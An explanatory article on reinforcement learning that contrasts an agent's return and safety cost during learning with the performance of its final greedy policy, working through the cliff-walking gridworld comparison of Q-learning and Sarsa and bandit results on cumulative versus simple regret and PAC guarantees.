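# Online Returns During Learning and Greedy Returns After Learning in Safety-Relevant Reinforcement Learning

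## What the two scores measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward at each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have tried the method on board games, robots, recommender systems and the cooling of data centres. The agent makes errors as it learns, and outside a simulation an error can damage equipment or injure someone.

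A reinforcement learning agent has two performance records. One covers the reward it earned and the damage it caused while learning, and the other covers how its final policy behaves after learning stops. An agent may cause many accidents before it reaches a safe final policy, or it may train without incident and fail afterwards. A developer who reports only one record can therefore mislead people about a system's safety, even if the figure is accurate.

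### Agents, policies and exploration

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the basic terms by describing a loop. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is its current situation as far as the task is concerned, and it chooses an action. The environment responds with a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to the action. A delivery robot might receive +10 for reaching the right door and −1 for every minute on the way. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy can prescribe one action for each state or give each action a probability.

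Many tasks divide into episodes, such as one game or one delivery. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Some tasks discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Chance affects both the environment and the choice of action, so the same policy produces different returns in different episodes. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return over all the episodes that could occur. In Murphy's formulation, the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

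At the start, the agent has no reliable information about which actions are good. Many algorithms estimate the return that will follow each action in each state, and revise these estimates with experience. The greedy policy always picks the action with the highest estimate. An agent that followed it from the start might never retry a good action that happened to turn out badly the first time. Agents therefore explore. Under the simplest exploration rule, ε-greedy, the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With four actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the top-rated action with probability 0.925, because the random choice sometimes picks that action too.

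The behaviour policy is the rule that picks the agent's actions during learning, including exploratory ones. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of this policy, including the effects of its random actions, while an off-policy algorithm learns the value of a different policy, usually the greedy one. Which type of algorithm is used can affect the route an agent learns to take beside a cliff, where a single random step may be fatal.

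### The two returns and the gap between them

Suppose that training lasts for T episodes, and write b_k for the behaviour policy in episode k. Online return is the average of J(b_k) over all T training episodes. In practice experimenters add up the rewards that the agent actually collected, which gives an estimate of that average. Now stop learning, switch exploration off, and write g_T for the greedy policy that remains. Greedy return is J(g_T). Adding and subtracting J(b_T), the expected return of the last behaviour policy, splits the difference between them:

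greedy return − online return = [J(g_T) − J(b_T)] + [J(b_T) − average of J(b_k)]

The exploration term, J(g_T) − J(b_T), is the effect of switching exploration off. Both policies use the same estimates and differ only in the exploratory actions. The progress term, J(b_T) − average of J(b_k), is the effect of moving from the earlier policies to the last one. In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot has an average return of 60 over training, its last behaviour policy is worth 80, and its greedy policy is worth 90. Its greedy return exceeds its online return by 30, with 10 from the exploration term and 20 from the progress term.

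The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for every algorithm and every task. Either term can be negative. Random actions usually reduce reward, but sometimes they help. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a small error in its estimates may shuttle forever between two chair legs under its greedy policy, where an occasional random turn would free it. The progress term is negative when an agent gets worse with training. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for fifty million steps in each of 20 runs, and its online return climbed and then collapsed. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) from before the collapse kept its high return when they tested it. Developers who report the return of their best checkpoint are therefore reporting a third quantity, which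 may be far higher than both the online return and the return of the final policy.

Most agents explore less as training goes on, so part of the progress term reflects a fall in random behaviour rather than better knowledge. In the experiments of *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026), the exploration rate falls from 0.90 to 0.03 over the first 1,200 episodes and stays there, while evaluation uses greedy actions. The exploration term does not vanish in such a design, because an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.03 still makes at least one random draw in about 95 per cent of hundred-step episodes.

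The average return during learning also depends on how long training lasts. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) describe a single run of a simple algorithm in a maze. Early on, one episode took so long that its discounted return was effectively zero. By the end, the agent reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of about 0.84 to 0.86. The average over the whole learning curve was 0.827, barely lower, because the run continued long after the agent had learned the maze. A hundred bad episodes at the start would lower the average far more in a run of 200 episodes than in a run of 100,000.

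Theorists usually express the same quantities as losses relative to J*, the expected return of the best possible policy. Cumulative regret is the sum of J* − J(b_k) over training, the total reward lost by not acting optimally. Simple regret is the loss from the one policy recommended at the end, which for the greedy policy is J* − J(g_T). Greedy return minus online return equals cumulative regret divided by T, minus simple regret.

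### Freezing an agent and switching off exploration

A frozen evaluation is a set of test episodes with learning paused. It is not necessarily greedy. *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (2022) describes evaluation with a fixed policy as setting the learning rate to 0 and suppressing exploration, but an experimenter can change these two settings independently. A frozen evaluation estimates J(b_T) with exploration on and J(g_T) with exploration off, so running both gives a direct estimate of the exploration term.

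Some agents have no ε to set to zero because their learned policy gives probabilities from which they draw actions. Switching off exploration in these agents means replacing the random draw with a fixed choice. Vandergrift and colleagues did this with SAC, an algorithm of this type, on a simulated running robot, and compared the result with online return over 30 runs of five million steps. They made the same comparison with DQN, an algorithm that estimates action values, over 50 runs of a simplified Breakout video game. In both cases, the curve from the test episodes was smoother and higher than the online curve.

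They call the gap "not that big", and for DQN the exploration schedule helps explain why. Its ε fell from 1.0 to 0.01 within the first 400,000 of four million steps, so only about one action in a hundred was random for the remaining 90% of training. The experiment shows that the two measurements differ even under mild exploration, but it is a poor guide to tasks where exploratory actions can, in the words of Vandergrift and colleagues, "dramatically derail the agent".

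The same split occurs when language models are trained on human preferences. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses a setting in which people give feedback on responses from a randomised policy, but only the response with the highest fitted reward counts in the evaluation.

### Safety cost

Reward alone is a poor record of harm. A courier robot that discovers a short cut across a busy road may earn more and endanger more people at the same time. Many researchers therefore use a safety cost, a signal separate from reward that records harm or entry into a forbidden state. Write C(π) for the expected safety cost of an episode under policy π. The training score is the average of C(b_k), the final score is C(g_T), and the identity carries over with C in place of J:

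C(g_T) − average of C(b_k) = [C(g_T) − C(b_T)] + [C(b_T) − average of C(b_k)]

Here a negative number is good, because it means the final policy does less harm per episode than the agent did in training. The designer usually sets a cost budget, which is the largest acceptable expected safety cost per episode.

Averages of harm need more careful interpretation than averages of reward. Suppose an agent causes 200 accidents in its first 1,000 episodes and none after that. It averages 0.2 accidents per episode after 1,000 episodes and 0.002 after 100,000, but the total is still 200. Where training takes place among people or on real machines, the total should be reported with the average.

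When episodes differ in length, agents can also rank differently depending on whether safety cost is averaged per step or per episode. The cost rate is a per-step average, the total safety cost over all of training divided by the number of training steps. Patterson and colleagues describe a similar problem with reward, in which one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another finds the goal in 100. When learning is measured by episode, the first agent seems to learn much faster because it has had about a hundred times as much experience by its second episode.

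Even an accurate average can be the wrong summary of performance. Patterson and colleagues note that a medical agent could maximise its average by treating some patients very well and others very badly, and that an agent learning to land a helicopter should never crash during the phase being evaluated. They suggest reporting worst-case performance in such settings. A short test may miss the worst case, because an accident that occurs once in a thousand episodes has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in thirty test episodes.

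### Four combinations of safe and unsafe

Here, training or the final policy counts as safe if its expected cost per episode stays within the budget. Each can be safe or unsafe, which gives four cases.

| | Final policy safe | Final policy unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Training safe** | A heating controller learns a household's routine without ever leaving a comfortable range of temperatures, and stays in that range afterwards. | A learner driver has no accidents while an instructor sits beside a second brake pedal, then has a collision when driving alone. |
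| **Training unsafe** | A kitchen robot breaks forty glasses while it learns to carry a tray, and none once it has learned. | A robot mower whose sensors miss garden hoses cuts through them while it learns and goes on doing so afterwards. |

Someone who looks only at the final policy will miss the forty glasses the kitchen robot broke while learning, and so cannot tell it from the heating controller. Looking only at training is likely to be the more serious mistake, because it does not distinguish the learner driver from the heating controller, and the driver will spend many more hours on the road alone than with an instructor. The instructor is an example of a safeguard, which is a person, filter or rule outside the learned policy that blocks or replaces its actions.

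### Which score suits which question

Patterson and colleagues distinguish between online and offline returns. They define online return as the reward an agent collects during regular operation, including while it explores and learns. Offline return is the result of periodic test episodes with learning paused. (It is unrelated to "offline reinforcement learning", in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data.) Greedy return is the last point on an offline curve, if exploration is turned off during the tests.

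Online and offline evaluation address different problems. Under online evaluation, an agent must balance immediate reward against learning, since every exploratory action may reduce reward now and may provide information that increases it later. Under offline evaluation, reward during learning does not count, so the agent only needs to gather data from which it can learn a good policy. An offline curve shows how a policy would perform if the agent had a learning phase of a given length and was then deployed unchanged. Patterson and colleagues list reporting offline performance while drawing conclusions about online performance as a common error. Readers who skip the caption can easily make the same mistake because the plots look alike.

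Vandergrift and colleagues apply the distinction to an agent that learns to control chemical dosing while it runs a water treatment plant. Nobody deploys the greedy policy of a given moment in that plant, so its quality does not measure the plant's losses. If exploratory doses damage the system, the damage lowers the online return but does not change the test result. Pausing the agent to test a fixed policy would also use up time on the real plant, and they argue that test episodes should count as part of its operation. They say that most papers on the best-known algorithms nevertheless report results from test episodes.

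Measuring greedy return after learning is reasonable when the aim is to find a good policy in a simulator, because simulated crashes do no damage and only the final policy is deployed. Online return is the natural measure when the simulator stands in for a place where the agent will learn while it works. Some cases fall in between. If an engineer supervises a factory robot during its first weeks, an evaluation could fairly begin when the engineer leaves, but only if the supervised weeks really are cheap and harmless, which someone has to check.

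Even online return can omit losses from tuning an algorithm. Researchers usually try many settings, such as different learning rates, before the run they report, and discard the failed attempts. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that nobody can do this in deployment, where a disastrous choice of settings has lasting consequences. An online return obtained with the best settings therefore understates the losses that would have come from finding those settings in the real environment.

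### Two other causes of a gap

A changed environment can also make an agent look better in training than afterwards. A robot that learned on dry floors may slip on wet ones. Its greedy return on dry floors is the same as before, but J is now measured on wet floors. Vandergrift and colleagues likewise treat the transfer of a policy from simulator to reality as a separate problem. The environment often changes just as learning ends, so a raw comparison of training records with field records mixes the effects of both changes. Testing the final policy in the training environment first separates these effects.

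The other cause is a reward that omits something people care about. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for removing dust but not penalized for breaking vases, its online and greedy returns can both be high while it breaks vases. Comparing the two returns can't reveal that both fail to capture what the owner wanted, because the comparison holds the environment and the reward fixed. A separate safety cost helps only with harms that someone thought to record.

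## A worked example: walking beside a cliff

The cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook has neither of these complications. The environment never changes, and the reward penalizes the only possible harm. All the randomness comes from the agent's exploration. Any gap between online and greedy return must therefore come from how the agent explores and learns, and the task is small enough to work out most of that gap by hand.

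### The grid and its three routes

The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, and its goal is the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are the cliff. Each step earns −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal.

The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal in 13 steps. A route one row further from the cliff takes 15 steps, and a route along the top row takes 17. An agent that makes no random moves never falls on any of them, so their greedy returns are −13, −15 and −17.

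### Two ways to update an estimate

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s. After each step the agent has received a reward r and reached a new state s′, and it corrects the estimate for the step it has just taken:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

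Inside the brackets, the reward plus the value of the new state, discounted by γ, forms a target. The algorithm moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards this target, where α is the step size, between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is 1 in the cliff task.

The two updates differ only in the value they use for the new state. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action in that state, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa uses the estimate for a′, the action the agent has chosen to take next, which may be a random one. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the five things the update needs. In the sample programs of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two algorithms are almost identical apart from this term, although Sarsa has to choose its next action before it can update.

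Suppose the agent steps right onto an edge cell seven steps from the goal, and its estimates for that cell are already correct for an agent that makes no further mistakes. The estimate for moving down is −113, because the fall gives a reward of −100 and crossing again from the start adds −13.

| Next action | Probability at ε = 0.1 | Estimate | Sarsa's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.925 | −7 | −8 |
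| Up | 0.025 | −9 | −10 |
| Left | 0.025 | −9 | −10 |
| Down, into the cliff | 0.025 | −113 | −114 |

Q-learning's target is always −8 because the best next action is to go right. Sarsa's target averages −10.75. The difference of 2.75 is the expected reduction in return because the agent might take one random action on this cell.

A single fall can make the two tables differ. With α = 0.5, a random choice to go down makes Sarsa change its estimate for stepping onto the cell from −8 to −61, while Q-learning leaves that estimate at −8. Q-learning's table also contains the −113 for moving down from the cell, but this value doesn't affect the estimates for earlier steps, because the update uses only the highest-valued next action. Over many visits, Q-learning's estimates approach the return from acting greedily from then on. Sarsa's estimates approach the return of the behaviour policy, and with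 a fixed ε they stay there, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

A variant called Expected Sarsa removes the randomness from this process by using the average over all possible next actions at every update, which is −10.75 in the example. Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) showed in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* that its updates have no variance in an environment where moves always succeed, so the agent can use a step size of 1.

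### What the edge route costs at ε = 0.1

An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks each particular wrong action with probability 0.025. On the edge route, eleven cells have an action that leads straight into the cliff. Ten of them lie directly above the cliff, and the other is the start, where the action is a step to the right. If the agent passes each cell once, it gets across without falling with probability 0.975^11, or about 0.76. Each fall sends it back to the start to try again, so it falls an average of 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32, times per episode.

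Those falls cost about 32 points per episode, and the successful crossing costs 13. Steps wasted before a fall, random sidesteps and repeat visits to risky cells add roughly 5 more. The online return is therefore near −50, against a greedy return of −13. The same method gives estimates for the other two routes, rounded to whole numbers:

| Route | Greedy return | Falls per episode at ε = 0.1 | Estimated online return at ε = 0.1 |
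|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | 0.32 | −50 |
| One row further back | −15 | 0.03 | −21 |
| Along the top | −17 | 0.03 | −22 |

Most of the remaining falls on the two longer routes happen at the start cell, which every route shares.

Sutton and Barto plot the reward per episode for both algorithms over 500 episodes at ε = 0.1. After the first episodes, Q-learning levels off at roughly −50, as estimated, and Sarsa at roughly −25, a few points below the estimates for the longer routes. Q-learning has learned the edge route, and Sarsa a path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning's greedy return is 2 to 4 points better than Sarsa's, but its online return is about 25 points worse, so the two scores rank the agents in opposite orders. In the identity given earlier, the exploration term for Q-learning is about 37 points.

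Sarsa's use of the top row is slightly odd, because at ε = 0.1 the two extra steps lose more reward than the added safety saves. To fall from the 15-step route, the agent must make two wrong moves in succession. This lowers the average return by about 10 × 0.025² × 100 = 0.6 points per episode, or a little over 1 when the steps needed to climb back are included. Sarsa probably uses the top row because its estimates are noisy. With a large step size, one unlucky fall can lower the estimates for a whole stretch of the grid for a long time. Experiments by van Seijen and colleagues support this explanation. Over 100,000 episodes, Sarsa came close to Expected Sarsa only at the smallest step size they tried, and its estimates diverged at large step sizes.

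Experiments by van Seijen and colleagues show Q-learning's online return getting worse because its greedy policy is improving. They explain that Q-learning first finds a route some distance from the cliff, then gradually shortens it until it runs along the edge. Each change raises the greedy return but also increases the number of falls. A developer watching only the online return might conclude that learning had gone wrong and stop training at a checkpoint with a worse greedy policy.

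Falls can also slow learning. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, point out that an agent that keeps falling collects less of the new experience it needs to find the best policy. In the grid, an agent that falls halfway along the cliff has to cross the first half again before it reaches the second.

### The exploration rate at which the best route changes

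The edge route saves two steps compared with the route one row back. In exchange the agent passes ten more risky cells, each with a chance ε/4 of a fall that costs about 100. The edge is the better route for an exploring agent only if

10 × (ε/4) × 100 = 250ε < 2, so ε < 0.008.

This first-order estimate ignores the chance of several mistakes in one episode and the progress that the agent loses in a fall. Including the lost progress would lower the threshold to about 0.0075. Either way, the shortest route is the best one to follow while exploring only if the agent acts at random less than once in a hundred steps. At ε = 0.1, passing a single edge cell lowers the return by 2.5 points on average, more than the entire detour does.

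Shani and colleagues define a quantity that locates such danger spots in any task, the expected loss from following the exploration rule for one action and acting perfectly afterwards. In the edge cell, taking one uniformly random action and then acting perfectly gives an average return of −34.5, compared with −7 for acting perfectly from the start, so the loss is 27.5. In the cell directly behind it, the loss is 1. Multiplying 27.5 by ε = 0.1 gives the 2.75-point difference between the two targets.

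The idea that exploration can change which action is best predates the cliff example's fame. It appears in the title of John (1994), *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes a three-state task in which, without exploration, one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. The order reverses when half of all actions are exploratory, with the first action worth 58.6 and the second 58.8.

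*On-Policy Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook at artint.info, shows the switch in a Sarsa agent on another small grid, where going up from the starting state leads past a dangerous cell. With 20 per cent exploration, the agent learns a value of 9.27 for going right and 7.90 for going up, so it goes right. With 10 per cent, the values are 13.04 and 13.95, so it goes up. Q-learning gives the two actions values of 19.48 and 23.28 whatever the exploration rate. The environment and the reward are the same in every case, so Sarsa's change of route is due entirely to the change in its exploration rate.

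### Letting exploration fade

Researchers commonly end exploration in one of two ways, both described in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023). They train with a fixed ε and then evaluate with ε = 0, or they lower ε to zero gradually during training. On the cliff, both methods lead Q-learning to the edge route, but they can lead Sarsa to different final policies.

If a developer trains Sarsa at ε = 0.1 and then freezes it, the agent keeps the estimates it formed while exploring. It still takes a detour around a danger that no longer exists, which lowers its return by 2 or 4 points per episode, but it does better than it did while exploring. Shani and colleagues prove that lowering the rate of exploratory actions never reduces the expected return of a policy that is optimal for the original rate. This guarantee covers exploration that occasionally replaces the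 chosen action, as ε-greedy does. It does not hold in general for the Gaussian noise that many robot controllers add to every action, because reducing that noise can worsen the performance of a policy that was optimal with it.

If ε instead declines towards zero during learning, Sarsa's estimates change too, and once random moves are rare enough, the edge route has the higher value even under the behaviour policy. Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa then reaches the optimal policy, provided that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often and becomes greedy in the limit. One suitable rule is ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c lies between 0 and 1. Both algorithms end up taking the edge route, with a return of −13.

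*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compares Q-learning and several of its variants on the cliff task under constant and declining exploration rates. All the algorithms earned more with the declining rate, ε = 1/√n(s), than with a constant ε of 0.1. Some variants did better than others in the long run with the constant rate, but the differences were close to zero with the declining rate.

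The exploration schedule affects the number of falls but not the limit. Suppose a Q-learning agent follows the edge route until it has visited each of the eleven risky cells 10,000 times. The expected number of falls is about 2,750 at a constant ε of 0.1, about 550 under ε = 1/√n(s), and about 24 under ε = 0.9/n(s). These figures are idealised because they assume that the agent knows the route from the start. Exploration that fades so quickly also leaves the agent little chance to correct a mistaken estimate, so the agent may take much longer to find a good route.

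Convergence can also take longer than any realistic training run. A Sarsa agent that walks one row back from the edge reaches an edge cell mainly by a random step down. With ε = 0.9/n(s), it takes that step into a given edge cell only about twice in its first 10,000 visits to the cell above it. But an edge cell needs over a hundred visits before its own exploration rate drops below 0.008. The agent may therefore keep its detour throughout training, even though the theorem still holds.

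Training without random exploration from the start can also work on the cliff. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, a Q-learning agent with ε = 0 found an optimal policy, while agents with ε of 0.1 and 0.2 earned less because they fell more often. An agent with ε = 0 may still try unfamiliar actions. If its estimates start at zero and every reward is negative, it will rate any untried action, including a step off the cliff, above one it has tried. In another task in the same work, however, random actions helped agents discover a more valuable goal when they might otherwise have settled for a nearby one.

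### Is Sarsa the safe algorithm?

Many readers take from the cliff the simple lesson that Sarsa is safer than Q-learning. *On-Policy Behavior*, a teaching page on rlbook.pages.dev, calls Sarsa safe in ways that Q-learning is not, and recommends it where exploration could break a robot. Zhong's *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* calls Sarsa a conservative algorithm after testing it on this one task. *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024) mentions the cliff when discussing how robots can learn from recorded data, and says that Sarsa learns the safer policy.

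The lesson holds for an agent that explores at a constant rate and already knows where the cliff is. With ε = 0.1, switching from the route along the edge to the one behind it reduces falls by about 90%. This is an advantage if the agent will keep exploring after deployment, and artint.info recommends Sarsa in that case. It suggests that Q-learning may suit an agent that learns beforehand and is then deployed without exploration.

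But Sarsa keeps its distance from the cliff only because its own random actions might push it over. If its exploration fades to nothing, then given enough time it walks along the edge just as a Q-learning agent does. If the ground then turns slippery, so that one step in ten goes in a random direction, both agents fall about 0.32 times per episode. Sarsa can also adapt to other disturbances it meets in training, such as a drink that makes its actions more random in the whisky and gold gridworld, or a supervisor who overrides its actions. But this adaptation, too, helps only if the disturbances persist.

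The comparison changes when the environment causes the slips. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) uses a version of the cliff in which the agent sometimes moves in a random direction regardless of what it chose, so turning exploration off does not remove the risk. If one move in ten on Sutton and Barto's grid went astray in this way, the arithmetic for the exploring agent would also apply to the greedy policy, and Q-learning would learn to walk one row farther from the cliff. Its preference for the edge is correct in the original task because the greedy agent there always moves in the direction it chooses.

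Sarsa also doesn't give falls any weight beyond their penalty in the reward. Suppose ε is 0.01. With a penalty of 100, an agent walking along the ten edge cells loses 2.5 points per episode to falls on average, so the two-step detour is worthwhile. With a penalty of 50, it loses only 1.25, so an accurate Sarsa agent takes the edge route and falls in about one episode in forty. *Beyond Expectations* makes a similar point with settings that give the short and long routes about the same expected reward. There, a standard algorithm that maximises expected return fell more often than one designed to avoid bad outcomes. A developer who wants few falls, whatever the penalty for falling, has to specify that separately, for example as a limit on expected falls.

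An off-policy agent can also avoid the cliff during training. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) tested G-learning, an off-policy method whose updates assume a partly random policy at first and a greedier one as evidence accumulates. With ε = 0.1, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa, because the policy it was learning about initially preferred routes far from the edge. The agent's protection therefore comes from the kind of future behaviour its estimates assume, and a designer can choose that assumption in more than one way.

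With any of these methods, the agent still has to discover the cliff. Sarsa's table contains no information about it at the start, so the agent learns the penalty for a fall by falling. A robot learning beside a real staircase could be wrecked before it learned to keep away from the edge, and a better online return after the first hundred episodes would not prevent that.

### How much depends on the design of the grid

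The cliff is a counterexample to the claim that the agent with the better final policy is always the better one to deploy while it is still learning. The conditions are favourable, with an unchanging environment and a reward that leaves nothing out, so the reversal didn't come from a faulty sensor or a badly specified goal.

The example doesn't show how often such reversals occur, or how large they are, in tasks not designed to produce them. Sutton and Barto placed the shortest route directly beside the cliff, and the size of the gap depends on the numbers they chose. A cliff with 100 edge cells would lower the switching point from 0.008 to about 0.0008. If the shortest route ran well away from the cliff, both algorithms could learn it and their scores would barely differ. A developer can make the same calculation for a real task with rough figures for the number of exposed steps, the chance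 of a bad exploratory action and the penalty for an accident.

The table of estimates is another simplification. The grid has fewer than fifty cells, so an agent can visit each one thousands of times and store a separate value for every action there. A robot with a camera rarely sees the same image twice, so it has to estimate the danger of one place from its experience of others. An agent with a table has to learn about each stretch of the cliff separately, whereas one with a neural network may generalize from one stretch and avoid the next, or generalize from safe ground and wrongly treat the next stretch as safe.

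## What theorems guarantee during learning and afterwards

A theorem covers every task that meets its assumptions, not just the cliff, so it can show whether an agent that does well while learning must end with a good policy. For reward, very low losses during learning limit how fast the final choice can improve. When there are also safety costs, an agent can keep its average cost within budget throughout training without ever having a policy that is both useful and within budget.

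### Cumulative and simple regret in a bandit

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest reinforcement learning task. It has one state and K options, called arms, and each trial of an option gives a random reward whose average never changes. The gap of an option is how far its average reward falls below that of the best option. Here the cumulative regret R_n is the total of the gaps of the options tried in each of n trials, and the simple regret r_n is the gap of the option recommended after those trials.

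Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, argued that cumulative regret matters in a trial on severely ill patients because every wrong treatment counts. Their example for simple regret is a company that tests several formulas of a skin cream and cares mainly about the one it will sell.

They then proved that a learner cannot do as well as possible on both. Suppose its expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times f(n) on every bandit whose rewards are 0 or 1. Take any three or more such options whose averages all differ and lie below 1. Then there is an order of the options for which

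expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × exp(−D × f(n))

Here Δ is the smallest gap above zero, and D is a constant that does not depend on n. The condition about order accounts for learners that succeed by luck, such as one that always picks the first option when that option happens to be the best. A later survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), gives the result as r_n ≥ exp(−C × R_n), where C depends on the reward distributions.

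The smaller f(n) is, the higher this floor on simple regret. The best algorithms for cumulative regret achieve f(n) = ln n, which makes the floor fall as a power of n, so the learner has to multiply its number of trials by a constant to halve it. A learner that tries all options equally often and recommends the one with the highest average does much better in the long run. Its simple regret falls exponentially, so a fixed number of extra trials halves it.

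### Why low regret leaves weak options untested

The proof relies on unlucky runs in which the best option and the worst both gave no reward every time the learner tried them. The learner then cannot tell which of the two is better. Averaged over the possible orders of the options, it fails to recommend the best one at least half the time.

Such runs are rare if the learner keeps trying. When the best option gives a reward half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand, and the chance of a hundred is less than one in 10³⁰. The floor therefore depends on how long the learner persists with an option that has given no reward. The learner can't distinguish that option from one that never gives a reward. Every trial of a truly worthless option adds to the regret, so a learner with low regret on all bandits has to give up after a few attempts, before it has enough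 evidence to rule the option out. If the learner allows about ln n attempts, the chance that the best option fails in all of them is a negative power of n.

An example with two options and 2,000 trials illustrates the trade-off, although the theorem itself needs at least three options. Suppose the options' mean rewards differ by 0.1, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the experimenter fixes the number of trials of each option in advance. If one option gets m trials and the other gets k, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, the chance that the weaker option ends with the higher average is at most exp(−2 × 0.1² / (1/m + 1/k)).

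| Trials of the weaker option | Trials of the better option | Reward lost during learning | Bound on the chance of a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | exp(−10), about 0.00005 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 10 | exp(−1.9), about 0.15 |

In this form, the inequality does not cover a learner that chooses its trials based on earlier results, as bandit algorithms do. It also overstates the risk. If both options give a reward of 0 or 1 and succeed about half the time, the chance of a wrong recommendation after 100 trials of the weaker one is closer to 0.025, and the recommendation loses an average of 0.0025 per use. The even split loses 90 more during learning and makes up that difference after about 36,000 uses. The better plan therefore depends on how many times the developer will use the result.

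### How serious the conflict is

The theorem concerns large numbers of trials. For moderate numbers, a learner designed for low cumulative regret can also make the better final recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues tested one called UCB, for upper confidence bound. At trial t it picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(α ln t / number of trials of that option)

The second term is a bonus for options the learner has seldom tried. In simulations with 20 options, UCB had lower simple regret than equal allocation at moderate n because it soon concentrated on the few options that might be best, while equal allocation gave each option only a twentieth of the trials. A designer can also trade off cumulative regret and simple regret by changing α. A larger α raises the bound on cumulative regret but makes simple regret fall faster, roughly as n to the power 2(1 − α) if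 the learner recommends the option it tried most.

The conflict is also limited to how fast regret falls. Bubeck and colleagues proved that whenever one learner can bring simple regret to zero, another can bring the average regret per trial to zero as well. The second learner explores for one trial, uses the current recommendation once, explores again, uses the new recommendation twice, and so on, using each new recommendation one more time than the last. After 20,000 trials, it has explored only about 200 times.

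*Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) extends research on the trade-off between regret and estimation accuracy to problems where each choice is a combination of options. It describes which learners are Pareto optimal, meaning that improving either their regret or their estimates would make the other worse. According to the paper, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2025) found the exact condition for Pareto optimality in ordinary bandits.

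### What a regret bound covers after learning

Low cumulative regret guarantees a low expected simple regret if the learner recommends one of its n past choices at random, because its expected simple regret then equals its expected cumulative regret divided by n. The same holds in tasks with many states. If a developer picks one of the T training episodes at random and deploys the policy the agent used in it, that policy's expected loss equals the average loss during training.

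A bound on total regret limits the average regret of the policies used during training, but not the regret of the last policy. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes with a total regret of 100, on a task where the worst policy has a regret of 1 per episode. A policy drawn at random from the training history has an average regret of 0.01. The last policy may have a regret of 1, because one bad episode adds only 1 to the total.

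Even a randomly drawn policy can be dangerous. If the whole regret of 100 came from 100 disastrous episodes, the developer has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a disastrous policy, which would then run in every episode of deployment. The regret bound guarantees even less about the greedy policy, because cumulative regret counts only the behaviour policies, and an agent that always explored may never have run its greedy policy.

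### PAC and Uniform-PAC guarantees

Another type of guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), limits the number of bad episodes instead of the total loss. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) compares the two types. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which its policy loses more than ε stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. The limit may depend on the size of the task, ε and δ.

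Dann and colleagues showed that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound can still make severe mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become rare enough. They pointed out that in drug treatment, a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects. A PAC bound limits the number of severe errors, but not losses smaller than ε. An algorithm can meet it while losing ε/2 in every episode, and many PAC algorithms stop learning once they reach the required accuracy.

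No algorithm can combine a PAC guarantee for small ε with an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Suppose a learner facing two options tries the apparently weaker one only a limited number of times. There is some chance that this option is actually better and its early results were unlucky, in which case the learner loses reward in every later trial.

Dann and colleagues proposed a stronger condition, Uniform-PAC, which requires the limits for all values of ε to hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm that meets this condition converges to optimal policies with at least that probability. If its limits grow in proportion to 1/ε², as the best ones do, its regret grows only in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the guarantee can fail with probability up to δ, and when it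 does, regret may grow without slowing.

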